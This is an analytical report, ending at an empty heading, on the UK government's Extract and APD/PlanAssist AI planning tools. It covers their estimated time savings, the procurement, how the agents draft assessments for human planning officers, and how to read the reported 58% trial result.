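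The government's figure of 255 hours saved comes from applying this to a council with about 600 documents, close to the national average. i.AI estimated that processing them by hand would take 515 hours, or about 51 minutes each. This average is above the usual 40 minutes because the slowest documents raise it. With Extract, the 400 documents with good drafts would take a quarter of the time, about 86 hours, and the 200 with poor drafts would take the full time, about 172 hours. That adds up to 258 hours. i.AI's more detailed model gave around 260, which is 255 hours less than doing the work by hand.

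The 255-hour estimate is uncertain. i.AI puts the saving at 40–55%, which for this council is 206 to 283 hours. Even that range depends on timings from a small number of users in test sessions, and i.AI says its confidence in them is low. It doesn't say how many people it timed. Staff in a research session also have an uninterrupted hour and a helper in the room. They would face more interruptions at their own desks, though regular users would get faster with practice.

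The biggest unknown is how long poor drafts take to fix, which i.AI had no data on. They account for two-thirds of the remaining time. i.AI thinks its assumption is too pessimistic, because every draft it saw was at least partly right. If the usable parts cut a quarter off the work, this council would save another 43 hours. But an officer also needs time to discover that a draft is poor, and ten minutes wasted on each of the 200 poor drafts would add 33 hours.

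i.AI's comparison starts once the council has a scan, so it leaves out finding the paper and scanning it. It also covers every record a council holds, including any already on the platform. Taking off the 20–25% that are already published would bring the average saving down to about 200 hours.

The calculation also assumes that the council would otherwise have done all the work by hand. Many councils have left their tree orders undigitised for decades and had no plans to start. If one of these councils uses Extract, it takes on 260 hours of new work rather than saving 255 hours on a 515-hour job. The data could be well worth the effort, but producing it adds to the planning department's workload in the short term.

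### Two government figures

A council only has to digitise its existing records once, so the 255 hours is a one-off saving, equal to about seven weeks of one person's time. Google DeepMind's *Unlocking UK house-building with AI-accelerated planning* (Larter and Thacker, 2026) says Extract should save the average council around 255 hours "a year", but that would require the council to find another 600 old documents every year. The government's announcement gave no period, and neither did Google's *Scaling the UK government's AI vision*. The announcement also confusingly described the 255 hours saved as "down from more than 500", when the whole job takes 515 hours by hand and 260 with Extract.

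Extract would save about 89,000 hours across all 348 authorities. Boring Magic gives a similar total of 75,000 to 95,000 hours, but for only 100,000 documents, less than half of the national stock. It assumed that Extract cuts an hour's work on every document to between 3 and 15 minutes. i.AI's figures imply a saving of about 25 minutes per document, including the poor drafts, or roughly 42,000 hours for 100,000 documents. i.AI's more cautious estimate is the better one, because Boring Magic led the alpha and uses the case study to advertise for similar work.

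*PM unveils AI breakthrough to slash planning delays* gave the government's other number, 250,000 hours a year, as the time that officers spend manually checking planning documents. Extract's data would "power new types of planning software" to reduce that time. A year later, the government said that Extract itself would slash the 250,000 hours. MHCLG's *Coverage of AI planning tools announcement* (2026) summarises the Press Association as reporting that Extract cuts an estimated 250,000 hours of checking each year, which treats the whole amount as the saving.

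Neither announcement explained where the estimate came from. The *Extract evaluation* doesn't explain it either, because i.AI timed people creating records but not officers looking things up afterwards. Digital records should make looking things up quicker, since software can check in seconds whether a house is inside a boundary. But the officer still has to work out what the restriction means for the application.

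Even saving all 250,000 hours would make only a small difference to planning departments. In *Is new AI tool the secret ingredient for ending planning delays?*, Thomas (2025), a planning lawyer at Browne Jacobson, called it a modest share of officers' working time and argued that the shortage of planners matters more. By a rough calculation, 250,000 hours is a little over 1% of the time planning staff work across all councils, assuming that the average council has about 36 planning staff, as the Home Builders Federation found, and that each works about 1,600 hours a year.

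The best evidence of a yearly saving comes from one council and doesn't involve Extract. According to MHCLG, Camden received 60% fewer planning-related calls after it published clearer data, and saved over 21 hours a month. That is about 250 hours a year, nearly the same as the one-off saving from digitising the records.

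## Late 2025 to May 2026: the contract for a decision-support tool and how the tool works

In October 2025, as Extract entered its alpha phase, the government began looking for a company to build APD. The tool would help officers decide householder applications, using the records Extract produces, planning policies and the applicant's drawings.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), i.AI's parent department, ran the competition on behalf of the buyer, MHCLG. According to the UK government's project page, DSIT used a new procedure under the Procurement Act 2023 that lets officials judge bidders on live demonstrations as well as paperwork.

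The call for bids went out on 27 October. Companies first answered a questionnaire, and the question on frontier AI and technical capability carried the most weight (40%), according to DSIT's tender notice, *MHCLG Augmented Planning Decisions* (2025). Thirty-five suppliers responded, and DSIT invited the five with the highest scores to bid, according to the invitation, *Augmented Planning Decisions (APD) Solution Procurement* (Hall, 2025).

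### The prototype contest

Each of the five firms had to build a working prototype at its own expense, and the notice allowed two weeks for this. After the first stage overran, Hall's revised timetable set the building period for 18 December to 12 January, which was longer but included Christmas and New Year. Demonstrations were to follow in Whitehall on 13 and 14 January, with two hours for each bidder.

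DSIT supplied 60 past planning cases with verified data. Each bidder had to complete at least ten test runs and present its own results: how many cases the prototype failed to finish, how often it reached the right decision, how often its reasoning was also right, and how often it wrongly recommended approval. DSIT planned to then give each bidder three new cases to process on the spot. The decisions were not yet public, so neither the bidders nor their AI models could have looked them up.

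Planners and other experts assessed the prototypes, according to MHCLG. They marked each criterion from 0 to 3. The criteria included whether the prototype cited the relevant part of a policy, showed where information was missing and explained how it dealt with conflicting policies. Assessors also gave prototypes credit for spotting things the original planning officer had missed. The demonstration counted for 40% of the final score, written answers for 40% and price for 20%.

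DSIT classed false approvals as critical errors, but a bidder could get full marks on this point even if its tool made many of them. The top score required an accurate count of these errors, a thorough explanation and a detailed plan for improvement. That is reasonable for an early prototype, but the contest did not show that the winner's tool rarely made such errors.

There were also few test cases for measuring them. Councils approve 90% of householder applications, so a program that approved everything would agree with officers nine times out of ten. If tested on three typical cases, it would agree with officers on all three 73% of the time. Ten cases would include about one refusal, and 60 would include about six, unless DSIT deliberately chose more refusals.

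### The award and the price

DSIT chose Google Cloud on 5 February 2026. The award notice, DSIT's *MHCLG Augmented Planning Decisions* (2026), names the four losing firms as AtkinsRéalis, Cognizant, Endava and PA Consulting, but gives no scores. The contract is with Google Cloud's European company, and the notice lists Google DeepMind and Faculty as associated organisations.

Google had already worked with the government on Extract, and Faculty on the 2024 planning chatbot. Paul Maltby, who leads Faculty's public services work, was previously MHCLG's chief digital officer. None of this shows that the competition was unfair, and one would expect a firm with experience of planning data to build a better prototype. In its tender notice, DSIT mentioned "high level market engagement" before the competition and said officials were satisfied that no supplier had gained an unfair advantage. Hall,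 however, wrote that no preliminary engagement had taken place.

The contract is worth £6,906,513 before VAT and £8,287,815.60 with VAT at 20%. The £8.2 million in MHCLG's summary of the June press coverage is the price with VAT, rounded down. DSIT had estimated £10 million including VAT, so the final price was about 17% lower, if both figures cover the same work.

The award notice estimates that the contract will run from 17 February 2026 to 17 May 2028, with a possible extension to 17 May 2029. The plan was a three-month alpha, a year of wider testing and preparation for national use, and a year of support. The wider testing would bring the number of councils to 12. MHCLG can end the contract after any phase with 30 days' notice. Hall's reasons for allowing this include costs that outweigh the benefits, councils that don't want to continue, and software that isn't ready. The £8.2 million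 is therefore probably the price of the whole programme, and MHCLG would pay less if it stopped early.

The alpha fell behind this timetable. Three months from 17 February would have ended on 17 May, but trials in Barnet, Camden and Dorset did not begin until early May.

MHCLG will own the new software written for the project, including the code that interprets planning policies, the screens officers use and any training data made from planning decisions. Google keeps its underlying language models and any changes to them. The competition opened with DSIT and MHCLG's *Procurement Specific Questionnaire for AI-Augmented Planning Decisions Tender* (2025). To reduce dependence on one company, its draft requirements included a tool that could switch automatically to another provider's model if the first one failed.

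### What the government asked for

The award notice specifies help with administrative and analytical work. The administrative work covers researching policies, producing citations and writing reports. The analytical work covers identifying material considerations, assessing compliance with policy, evaluating the planning balance and setting out the reasoning for a decision.

The planning balance is the weighing of a scheme's benefits against its harms. For example, an extension might be wider than the council's guideline but give a disabled resident a downstairs bathroom. No measurement can settle whether the bathroom justifies the extra width.

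MHCLG's public description is narrower. In June it wrote that the tool would handle "time-consuming administrative work" and that officers would still balance competing considerations. Both accounts can be true if the tool produces a provisional view and the officer makes the final decision. But an officer who starts with a written conclusion may approach the case differently from one who starts with only the facts, especially if the conclusion seems reasonable and the officer has many other cases waiting.

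The time target in the contract documents is also looser than the one in the publicity. The target in the notice is to cut processing from more than eight weeks to about four, but this excludes anything the software can't affect, including the 21-day consultation, site visits, outside experts' replies and committee dates. The questionnaire also sets a maximum of four weeks "outside of consultation period".

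Read literally, that would allow a decision to take seven weeks, with three for consultation and four for everything else. The homeowner would then get an answer only one week before the legal deadline. The June announcement promised to cut the whole wait to four weeks. The trial result that Google DeepMind published in the autumn was a cut of "up to 58%" in assessment time (Larter and Thacker, 2026, *Speeding up planning decisions with AI*).

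The notice also gives a long-term vision of "near-instant decisions for straightforward applications". Homeowners can't get a decision that quickly while the 21-day consultation remains. MHCLG's June wording, "near instant processing for routine decisions", is closer to what software could achieve. The tool could draft an assessment within minutes of an application arriving, then update it when the consultation closes.

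Even then, the questionnaire requires an officer's explicit approval before the council can publish any decision, and bars the system from issuing one by itself. If the officer reads the drawings and visits the site, the decision will not be near-instant. It could be near-instant only if the officer approved the draft with little checking, or if the government removed the requirement for approval. MHCLG has ruled out removing it, writing that a human planning officer will always be involved.

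The draft requirements specified a system that could process 5,000 applications a day. English councils decide about 600 householder applications each working day, and fewer than 1,200 applications of all types in the official count. The spare capacity would allow for busy periods and for the government's plan to extend the tool to other minor consents.

### What the agents do

Maltby and Leow describe APD as giving each officer a "team of AI agents". An agent here is a language model that works through a task in several steps. Unlike a simple chatbot, which just answers the question it receives, an agent can open a document, search a database or make a calculation, and then use the result to choose its next step. APD's agents prepare material for the officer and have no power to grant or refuse permission.

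The tool first extracts the main details from the applicant's form and drawings, compares them with local maps and points out anything missing. According to Larter and Thacker, it puts the site information on one screen, so the officer doesn't have to search through several PDFs.

It then looks for constraints on the site and the national and local policies that apply. The questionnaire calls for it to use data on Conservation Areas, Article 4 Directions, Tree Preservation Orders and listed buildings. At this step, APD depends on the records that Extract helps councils create. If a council has never digitised a tree order, the tool may miss that constraint.

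For each relevant policy, the tool provisionally assesses whether the scheme complies, with a citation the officer can open. Under the draft requirements, it would also find relevant past decisions and take them into account. This could make decisions more consistent, but it could also repeat old mistakes. For example, if a council has been too lenient about large extensions, the tool would have many precedents for approving another.

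The tool also summarises comments from neighbours and specialists, picking out the main objections. It then drafts the officer report, including the reasons and any proposed conditions, and recommends approval, approval with conditions or refusal.

When there are only a few comments, checking the summary against them may take as long as reading them without it. The summary should save more time on an application with 80 objections that mostly repeat the same points, but the officer still needs a way to find any letter that raises something new.

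### An illustrative case: a two-storey side extension in a Conservation Area

*This case is invented. The house, policies, comments and tool outputs are examples, not results from a trial.*

The house is in a row of Edwardian semi-detached pairs. It is 6.4 metres wide, with a 4.4-metre gap between it and the next pair. The owner wants to add a two-storey side extension that would leave a gap of one metre. Under the council's policy, a side extension should be no more than half as wide as the original house (3.2 metres here) and set back at least one metre from the front wall. Another policy protects gaps between buildings where they contribute to the area's character.

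| Step | What the tool produces | What the officer must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Check the submission | A warning that the form gives the width as 3 metres but the drawing shows 3.4, and that there is no heritage statement | Whether to ask for corrected documents, and whether the architect's covering letter says enough about heritage |
| Find constraints and policies | The Conservation Area, a protected beech next door, the relevant policies, and no Article 4 Direction | Whether the records are complete, and whether the beech is where the map shows it |
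| Assess compliance | A finding that the extension is 20 centimetres too wide but far enough back, with a quotation about gaps from the council's appraisal of the area | Whether the extra width matters, and whether losing most of the gap would harm the area's character |
| Summarise responses | Three objections about the gap, one about light to a neighbour's kitchen and one about house prices, with a note that prices are not a planning matter | How much light the kitchen would lose, and whether the summary omits anything important |
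| Draft the report | A section concluding that the extension would look smaller than the main house, with a similar approval at number 18 as support | Whether number 18 is a fair comparison, and whether the reasoning still holds after a site visit |
| Recommend a decision | Approval, with conditions on matching brick and protecting the beech's roots, and low confidence about the effect on character | Whether to accept, change or overrule the recommendation |

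The tool caught the wrong measurement on the form, which could have caused an argument with the applicant weeks later. It also found the tree, which is not on the applicant's land and which the application didn't mention.

At the site, however, the officer sees that number 18 is the last house in the row. Its extension faces an open field, so it didn't close a gap. The tool correctly cited the council's approval of a two-storey side extension there, but that decision isn't comparable. An officer who only checked that the citations were accurate would probably miss this.

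The officer also notices that the gaps give views of mature trees behind the houses and that every other pair in the row still has its gap. The officer concludes that the extension would harm the Conservation Area, although another officer might reasonably think the set-back and the remaining metre were enough.

The officer could overrule the tool and refuse permission, or could tell the architect that a narrower extension might be acceptable and invite new drawings. Officers often negotiate in this way, but it is not one of the three recommendations Maltby and Leow list. A tool that assesses only the submitted drawings could encourage quicker refusals of schemes that a phone call might have fixed.

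The tool could complete the first three steps on the day the council validates the application, but consultation comments may keep arriving for another three weeks. If the neighbour's letter about the kitchen arrives on the last day, the tool has to revise the draft, and the officer has to check whether the conclusion has changed. An officer who has already read a draft recommending approval might give the letter less attention than it deserves.

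### What the tool records and what the officer can change

APD records its work so that people can later see how it produced an assessment. The draft requirements include a log that nobody can alter, running from the arrival of the application to the final decision. It should include each assessment step, the officer's review, the times, and the versions of the software and AI model. It should also keep the input data, policy references, chain of reasoning and confidence scores in a form that non-experts can understand.

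The version numbers matter because AI models change, and their answers can vary between runs, as Extract's did. If a neighbour challenged the decision a year later, the council might not be able to reproduce the draft by putting the application through the tool again, so it would need the original record.

In the invented case, the log would record that the tool relied on number 18 and that the officer rejected the comparison after visiting the site. It would be weaker evidence of why the tool had recommended approval, because a language model's written explanation doesn't always match what determined its answer. Larter and Thacker nevertheless describe the record as a "clear chain of thought". The log can reliably show which documents the tool opened and what it wrote about them.

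The officer can add to the draft, edit its reasoning or reject its recommendation. Under the draft requirements, the tool must also escalate cases where its confidence is low or policies conflict, so officers know what to check most carefully. This works only if the confidence scores are accurate. In the example, a low score for character would direct the officer to the right issue, but the tool might have given the poor comparison with number 18 as high a score as the measurements.

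The questionnaire asks for a system that records the officer's reasons for choosing a different outcome, tracks how often this happens and uses the changes to improve the tool. Rejecting a recommendation could therefore take more effort than accepting it. An officer who agrees only has to approve the draft, so a busy officer with mild doubts might approve it too.

It also makes the override rate hard to interpret. If officers reject only 2% of recommendations, the tool may be very good, or the officers may not be checking it carefully. One way to tell is to have other officers assess some of the same applications without seeing the tool's draft, then compare the two sets of decisions.

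## 17 June 2026: what the government announced and promised

On 17 June the government presented Extract and APD together. Every council could already use Extract, but APD was only about six weeks into its first trials. The press release *AI tool to slash planning decision times* called them "2 new AI tools" but elsewhere called Extract "existing AI". The Prime Minister had unveiled Extract a year earlier.

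### What was ready and what was not

The government announced that any council could now use Extract. i.AI had opened it to all councils on 4 June, according to its archived page on the UK government website. Around 60 local planning authorities saw a demonstration that day at an event in Liverpool. i.AI says it knows of no earlier case of a central government team building an AI service and rolling it out to councils.

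By 17 June, 50 LPAs, about one in seven, were using Extract and had put more than 1,000 documents through it, mostly Tree Preservation Orders. MHCLG described this as the work of the "first few weeks", but only 13 days had passed since 4 June, so the count probably includes some documents from the final tests. The count is less than 1% of the number of records that councils have yet to publish.

The government had promised Extract to every council by spring 2026 and roughly met that date, on 4 June. It did not repeat its other promise from 2025, to extend the tool to every type of planning document and help councils digitise all of theirs by the end of 2026. Extract launched with three types, and MHCLG later told a reader that it was running a closed pilot for two more: planning conditions and section 106 agreements, the contracts in which developers commit to things like affordable housing.

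APD was available only in Barnet, Camden and Dorset. Barnet and Camden are London boroughs, although the government's summary called the areas "three English counties". All three councils volunteered, and MHCLG chose them because their areas and computer systems differ. MHCLG expected the prototype to change significantly during the trials.

MHCLG planned to decide at the end of the summer whether to extend testing to nine more LPAs for 12 months. The press release gave the number as "up to 10", but nine matches the contract, which allows for 12 councils in total.

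The government promised a national rollout "by 2027" in the main text of its press release and "from 2027" in the notes. A 12-month test that started in autumn 2026 would finish in autumn 2027, so the government could meet the earlier date only by releasing the tool before the test ended. Two days later, MHCLG wrote more cautiously of a "potential wider rollout in 2027" that would depend on the evidence. Larter and Thacker, writing for Google DeepMind, left out that condition and said the government planned to make the tool available to all councils from 2027.

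### The commitments

| Commitment | Deadline | Evidence needed to judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Cut householder decisions from eight weeks to four "in an average case" | None | Average times before and after, in the same councils |
| Have a qualified planning officer review and approve every assessment | From the start | Records of who approved each one, and how closely they checked it |
| Publish three national datasets on the Planning Data Platform | None | The share of each council's records on the platform |
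| Extend the APD trials to up to 10 more councils, if results are good | Later in 2026 | The number of councils that joined |
| Offer APD nationally, if results are good | "By" or "from" 2027 | The number of councils with access |

The government published no baseline for its promise of four weeks. Eight weeks is the legal limit, but the government did not show that it is also the average wait. Councils differ so much in how often they meet the limit that the same tool could halve the wait in one place and barely change it in another. The government also didn't say whether it would count the four weeks from the day the owner applies or from the day the council accepts the application as valid. Whether four weeks is feasible depends largely on the 21-day consultation.

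Faculty's chief executive stated the aim as a promise in the press release: "we will help cut approval times on simple renovations in half".

The partners also described the officer's role differently. Larter and Thacker wrote that officers "review every line the tool generates". The government promised that a qualified officer would review and approve each assessment, and MHCLG promised that a human officer would "always be involved in the decision-making process". An officer who skimmed a draft and approved it would satisfy MHCLG's wording but not Google DeepMind's. The government did not define "qualified", and councils can employ planning officers who are not chartered members of the Royal Town Planning Institute (RTPI), the planners' professional body.

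The data commitment is also vague, because it doesn't specify whether the datasets must be complete. The government called it a "goal" that the three datasets "will be published", but the platform already held some records of each type. If a partial dataset counts, the government had already met the goal when it announced it. For the datasets to be complete, councils would have to add about 160,000 tree orders. The 255 hours that Extract should save the average council is a forecast, so it doesn't belong on the list.

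### Who welcomed it, and on what terms

The government published supportive statements with the announcement, and MHCLG's press office then reported that the Royal Institute of British Architects (RIBA), the RTPI, the Digital Task Force for Planning and the Planning Officers Society had welcomed it. Only RIBA commented on using AI to speed up applications. The other three praised Extract, the much less controversial tool because it digitises records and has no part in recommending decisions.

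Rachel Fisher, the RTPI's chief executive, called Extract a "refreshing update" for departments whose technology can be out of date, but added that a planner's work "should never be fully autonomous". The Planning Officers Society, which represents senior planners in councils, called Extract "game changing" because it gets data out of PDFs. Its chair said the society looked forward to more announcements as MHCLG's investment "bears fruit", and attached no conditions to the praise.

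RIBA's president, Chris Williamson, welcomed the government's "willingness to experiment" provided that architects and planners kept "critical human oversight" to protect design quality. He cited RIBA research in which 80% of practices reported significant delays from planning backlogs and more than 10% had abandoned projects. Those figures cover architects' projects in general, so they are weak evidence of how long a homeowner waits for a planning decision on an extension.

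Graham Stallwood, the Planning Inspectorate's interim chief executive, said it was "following closely" the work on both tools, but the Inspectorate did not endorse either. He said its AI guidance keeps people responsible for the information they submit, and promised to keep that guidance under review. The Inspectorate's caution makes sense because it hears appeals against councils' refusals, some of which may in future begin as APD drafts. It is also one of the experts advising MHCLG on how APD should handle policy and precedent, so it will need to keep that advice separate from its appeal work.

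Council staff who had used the tools were positive. A planner at Stoke-on-Trent said Extract's data was "100% accurate", though from a small sample. i.AI's user testing had included the Stoke tree order that Extract could not place on a map, so the council's sample probably missed the hardest cases. MHCLG reported that planners testing APD thought it improved their job satisfaction, but did not say how many it had asked.

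The early press coverage was mostly descriptive. MHCLG's press office had offered the story to the Press Association and briefed journalists before publication, according to MHCLG's own summary of the coverage. Eichler (2026) repeated the government's account in *AI tools aimed at modernising planning unveiled*, for the trade site LocalGov, and quoted only a minister. Google also promoted both projects at its Cloud summit in London, according to Telecompaper's *Google Cloud supports UK local government digital planning tool projects*.

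Two news outlets added to the government's account. The Telegraph reported that APD would "suggest decisions", a plainer description than the government's "an initial assessment". Politico described a link to Google Street View, which could help an officer judge how an extension would look from the road, but not how it would affect the garden behind.

MHCLG acknowledged that planners and the public had concerns about AI in public services but did not list them. In 2026, unions and councils directed most of their public criticism at other parts of the planning system. UNISON campaigned about vacant posts, and councils objected to the new committee rules that the government promoted alongside the tools.

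### Extensions and the 1.5 million homes

The government presented both tools as part of its push to build 1.5 million homes in England during this Parliament. Loft conversions and rear extensions enlarge existing homes, so approving them faster does not directly add to that total. The argument is that if officers spend less time on extensions, they will have more time for housing schemes. This will produce more homes only if APD saves a useful amount of time, councils spend that time on housing schemes, and a shortage of officers is what is holding those schemes back.

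Google DeepMind has since reported a saving of up to 58% of assessment time in the trials (Larter and Thacker). Neither the government nor Google has estimated how many hours that would save across England. MHCLG wrote that householder and similar applications make up around 70% of an officer's workload. That figure appears to count applications rather than time, and one large housing scheme can occupy an officer for months.

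If a householder case took seven hours of an officer's time and APD halved that, the saving over the 151,900 cases decided in the year to March 2026 would be about 530,000 hours. That is the work of some 330 full-time officers, or roughly one for each council. The gain would be worthwhile, and similar in size to the 300 graduate and apprentice planners whom the government is already paying to recruit and train, but it would not end the shortage. The Home Builders Federation (HBF) found that the average council was about eight planning staff short.

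It is less certain that the time saved would go to housing schemes. The announcement did not require councils to use it there, and a council could instead clear its backlog of applications for house extensions or leave a post empty to save money. The officers whose time is saved may also lack the right skills. Councils often give householder cases to junior officers, while large schemes need people who can negotiate with developers and judge specialist reports on drainage or ecology. In its 2025 survey, MHCLG found that senior posts in the teams that handle applications were among the hardest to fill, and in November 2026 it again reported pressure in senior and specialist roles.

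Senior staff would still save some time, because they usually check junior officers' reports before the council issues a decision. Junior officers could also move on to bigger cases sooner. But many of them learn to assess a scheme and write a report by working on extensions, and they may learn less from editing a draft.

The evidence that large schemes are slow is better. In the first quarter of 2026, LPAs decided only 19% of major applications within the 13-week limit, and 77% of major decisions involved an agreement to take longer or a similar arrangement, according to *Planning applications in England*. Housing Today reported that almost nine in ten planning departments told HBF they were short of staff, up from 80% a year earlier. HBF's *Planning on Empty* (2026) warns that planning reform may not deliver its full benefits without sustained investment in planning teams.

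In 2025 developers also sought detailed permission for 303,000 homes, 19% more than the year before, and outline permission for 206,000, up 54%. The two figures overlap because a scheme can need both kinds of permission. But Traviss (2026) reported in *Planning permission for new homes reach record low, HBF report finds* that permissions fell 21% in the latest quarter.

Overstretched planning departments could produce that pattern, but so could slow section 106 negotiations or late replies from bodies responsible for highways or water. Weaker proposals could too, since LPAs refuse about a quarter of residential applications. The permission figures are also uncertain. In June MHCLG withheld its own estimate of homes permitted while it checked the data from its contractor, Glenigan, which has long supplied HBF's figures too.

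Timing is a bigger problem for the government's argument. England gained 203,690 homes in 2025–26, 2% fewer than the year before, according to MHCLG's *Housing supply* (2026). The target requires an average of 300,000 a year. The *UK Housing Review* forecasts around one million homes by July 2029, according to Scottish Housing News' *England on course to miss 1.5 million homes target by a third*. *CIH warns 1.5m homes target on course to be missed* (Brundrett, 2026) reports the same warning of a 500,000 shortfall from the Chartered Institute of Housing, which publishes the review.

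If APD's wider test ends in autumn 2027, a national rollout would start less than two years before the deadline. Officers would need time to learn the tool, and a large site can take years to go from application to finished homes. APD may help planning departments a lot, but it is unlikely to add many homes by July 2029.

Extract has a slightly more direct connection to housebuilding. MHCLG expects published data to help developers spot unsuitable land before they apply, which could save them and the council work on an application that would fail. It has not estimated how many homes would result.

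### The National Scheme of Delegation

In the same press release, the government also promoted a way to speed up decisions without AI, the National Scheme of Delegation, which limits what committees of councillors can decide. The government had planned to start the scheme on 30 September but gave councils an extra month to rewrite their constitutions, according to the UK government's *Planning committee reform* (2026).

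Officers must now decide all small commercial and small housing schemes as well as householder applications, as the UK government set out in its draft guidance. These rules do not apply to national park authorities or the Broads Authority, according to MHCLG's *Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), so a park authority can still send an application for an extension to its committee.

By default, an officer will decide larger schemes. A case goes to committee only if it meets criteria in the regulations and both a nominated officer (usually the head of planning) and a nominated councillor (usually the committee's chair) agree to send it. The minister described this arrangement in a written statement on the UK Parliament website. The criteria concern whether a scheme raises issues of significance, and many people who responded to the consultation wanted a clearer definition of "significance". Councils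 must publish the cases that the pair considered and the reasons for each choice. Committees can have no more than 13 members.

The government said the delegation scheme would speed up decisions on "larger home extensions and loft conversions". It could save several weeks for a homeowner whose case would have gone to committee, because many committees meet only about once a month. But few homeowners were in that position. Officers already made 96% of decisions, leaving about 2,500 for committees in the first quarter of 2026 across all types of application. APD could shorten many more cases than the delegation scheme, but by less time each.

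The delegation scheme has the stronger link to new homes because it covers applications to build housing. LPAs approved 24,500 minor residential applications in the year to March 2026, and councils can no longer send applications of that size to committee. Officers were probably deciding most of them already, so the extra speed may be modest. MHCLG also expects fewer appeals, because committees will have fewer chances to refuse applications that their officers recommended approving.

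Opposition to the scheme was much more vocal than opposition to the AI tools. The consultation on the draft regulations drew 611 responses, 333 of them from individuals, many of whom rejected the idea outright because they thought it would weaken local democratic oversight. In August, *Councils warn planning reforms will hand more power to developers* (Eichler, 2026) reported county council leaders' warning that new planning rules could shift power towards developers.

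The Local Government Association (LGA), which represents councils, argued that each council should choose its own arrangements. Carl Cashman, who chairs the LGA committee responsible for planning, supported a more efficient system but said "we do not believe the Government's plans address this". The government must publish a review by 31 October 2028, but the LGA wants it a year earlier (Eichler, 2026, *LGA urges earlier review of planning rules over democratic concerns*). A review in late 2027 would come at about the time the wider APD test is due to end, so ministers could look together at how both changes affect householder decisions.

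## June to December 2026: trial results, PlanAssist and the 58% figure

On 31 October 2026 Google DeepMind announced that the tool had cut the time needed to assess a householder application by "up to 58%" in the trials in Barnet, Camden and Dorset, according to Larter and Thacker. By then APD had been renamed PlanAssist, and within days the press reported that 12 more councils would test it.

In June the government promised to shorten the homeowner's wait, but the 58% figure is a saving in assessment work, which takes up only a small part of that wait.

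### From three councils to 15

A few weeks into the trials, MHCLG said they were meant to show whether the prototype "genuinely delivers value" for planning officers. Ross Houston, Barnet's cabinet member for homes, said the borough had one of the busiest planning departments in the country and that joining early gave it direct influence on the tool's design.

Augmented Planning Decisions became PlanAssist in September or October. i.AI's page on the UK government website still used the old name and listed the tool as an alpha when it was archived on 2 September. Google DeepMind was calling it PlanAssist by the end of October.

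The expansion is larger than any of the June plans. MHCLG had expected to add nine councils, *AI tool to slash planning decision times* said up to 10, and i.AI's page said 10. In November, GadgetBond's *UK rolls out Google DeepMind's PlanAssist AI for housing decisions* (2026) and Blake's *PlanAssist Cuts UK Planning Time by 58% in Pilots* (2026) both put the number of additional councils at 12. That would bring the total to 15, three more than the contract planned for.

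The total is more likely to be 15 councils than 12, because both outlets wrote that the 12 were additional and both were probably working from Google DeepMind's announcement. They may have misunderstood, since the original three councils plus nine new ones would also make 12. Blake does not name the new councils.

Blake also does not say how long the next phase will last. In June, MHCLG planned for it to last 12 months. Counted from November 2026, that would leave almost none of 2027 for the promised national rollout.

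MHCLG had said it would expand the trials only if the prototype showed "clear benefits", and its contract lets it stop after any phase. It decided to continue, so officials were presumably satisfied with the results. However, MHCLG had not said in June how large the benefits needed to be, so the decision is weak evidence of how good the results were.

### What the 58% measures

Blake describes the result as a cut in the time planning officers spend on householder assessments. That is a more useful measure than the early speed claims for Extract, which were based only on the computer's time.

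In June, Larter and Thacker had given a different goal, to help officers cut "application decision times" by 50%. The 58% figure does not show that the tool has beaten this target, because a decision time runs from application to decision and includes weeks when nobody is working on the case. If the 58% applied to the full eight weeks, councils would be deciding applications in about 23 and a half days, only two and a half days after the shortest possible consultation, which is implausible for a prototype in its first trial.

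"Up to" means that 58% is the highest result, so the average must be lower unless every result was the same. Larter and Thacker's phrase "across local authorities" suggests that they were comparing councils, in which case 58% is probably the average saving in the best of the three. If the other two saved 40% and 25%, for example, the average across the three would be 41%. The figure would be much weaker if it came from the best single case, because some applications are quick to assess with or without AI.

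GadgetBond's summary reported a cut of 58%, omitting "up to". Blake's headline and article kept those words, but the web page's shorter title left them out.

The number of cases matters because house extensions vary so much. One officer might need two hours for a simple rear extension and ten for a contested one in a Conservation Area. Suppose the tool really halved assessment time in all three councils, and each council timed ten cases with it and ten without. If the standard deviation of the times was half their average, the largest of the three measured reductions would typically be around 58%, purely by chance. With 100 cases timed with the tool and 100 without in each council, it would typically be about 53%.

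The councils had enough applications for the larger test. An average council decides about 480 householder applications a year, so three average councils would together decide about 480 in four months. Blake does not say how many cases the pilots timed.

The councils' basis for comparison is also unknown. An officer normally collects a site's history, constraints and policies from several places, and ordinary software can remove some of that work. According to i.AI, modern digital planning software has reduced invalid applications by 60% and overall processing time by 45%. A council that still works mainly from PDFs therefore has more to gain from PlanAssist than one that already uses such software, and part of its gain would come from having the information in one place.

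The best test would have the same officers assess similar applications with and without the tool. Comparing the trial with the previous year would be weaker, because councils received fewer applications in early 2026 than a year before. Officers may also work faster when they know someone is timing them. Since MHCLG expected the prototype to change significantly during the trials, results from May and September could come from quite different versions.

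### Five officer hours in an eight-week wait

Suppose a householder case takes five hours of an officer's time. A 58% cut would save 2.9 of those hours. A full-time officer works nearly 300 hours over eight weeks, so even before the cut, an officer works on the case for less than 2% of that time, and the application spends the rest waiting.

Saving 2.9 hours makes almost no direct difference to the homeowner, but it can shorten the wait by weeks if the application is in a queue.

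For example, an officer might spend 25 hours a week on householder cases and finish five. If five more arrive each week and 15 have finished consultation and are waiting for the officer, each case waits about three weeks. At 2.1 hours a case, the officer could finish nearly 12 a week, so the queue would shrink by almost seven a week and clear in just over two weeks. After that, homeowners would get their decisions about three weeks sooner.

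This works only if the officer keeps spending 25 hours a week on extensions until the queue has gone. If the council moves the saved time to housing schemes straight away, the officer will still finish five cases a week and the other 15 will still be waiting. Homeowners would notice no change even though officers would be much more productive.

The government wants faster decisions on extensions and more time for housing. In this example, a council can have both if it clears the queue first. The officer would then need only 10.5 hours a week to keep up with new extensions and could spend the other 14.5 on larger schemes. Naisha Polaine, Barnet's executive director for growth, described a similar order in June, saying the saved time would go towards faster decisions for residents, which would in turn help the borough meet its housebuilding targets.

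Real queues are less regular, because applications arrive in bursts and officers take leave. The 114,600 applications undecided at the end of March amount to nearly 22 weeks of decisions at that quarter's rate, though some are large schemes or have stalled for reasons unrelated to staffing. *Resource shortages blamed for planning delays* (Eichler, 2026) reports that 69% of respondents in research by AtkinsRéalis, one of the firms that lost the contest to build APD, named a lack of resources in planning authorities as the main cause of delays. If they are right, a tool that saves officers' time is aimed at that cause.

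### Can councils decide in four weeks?

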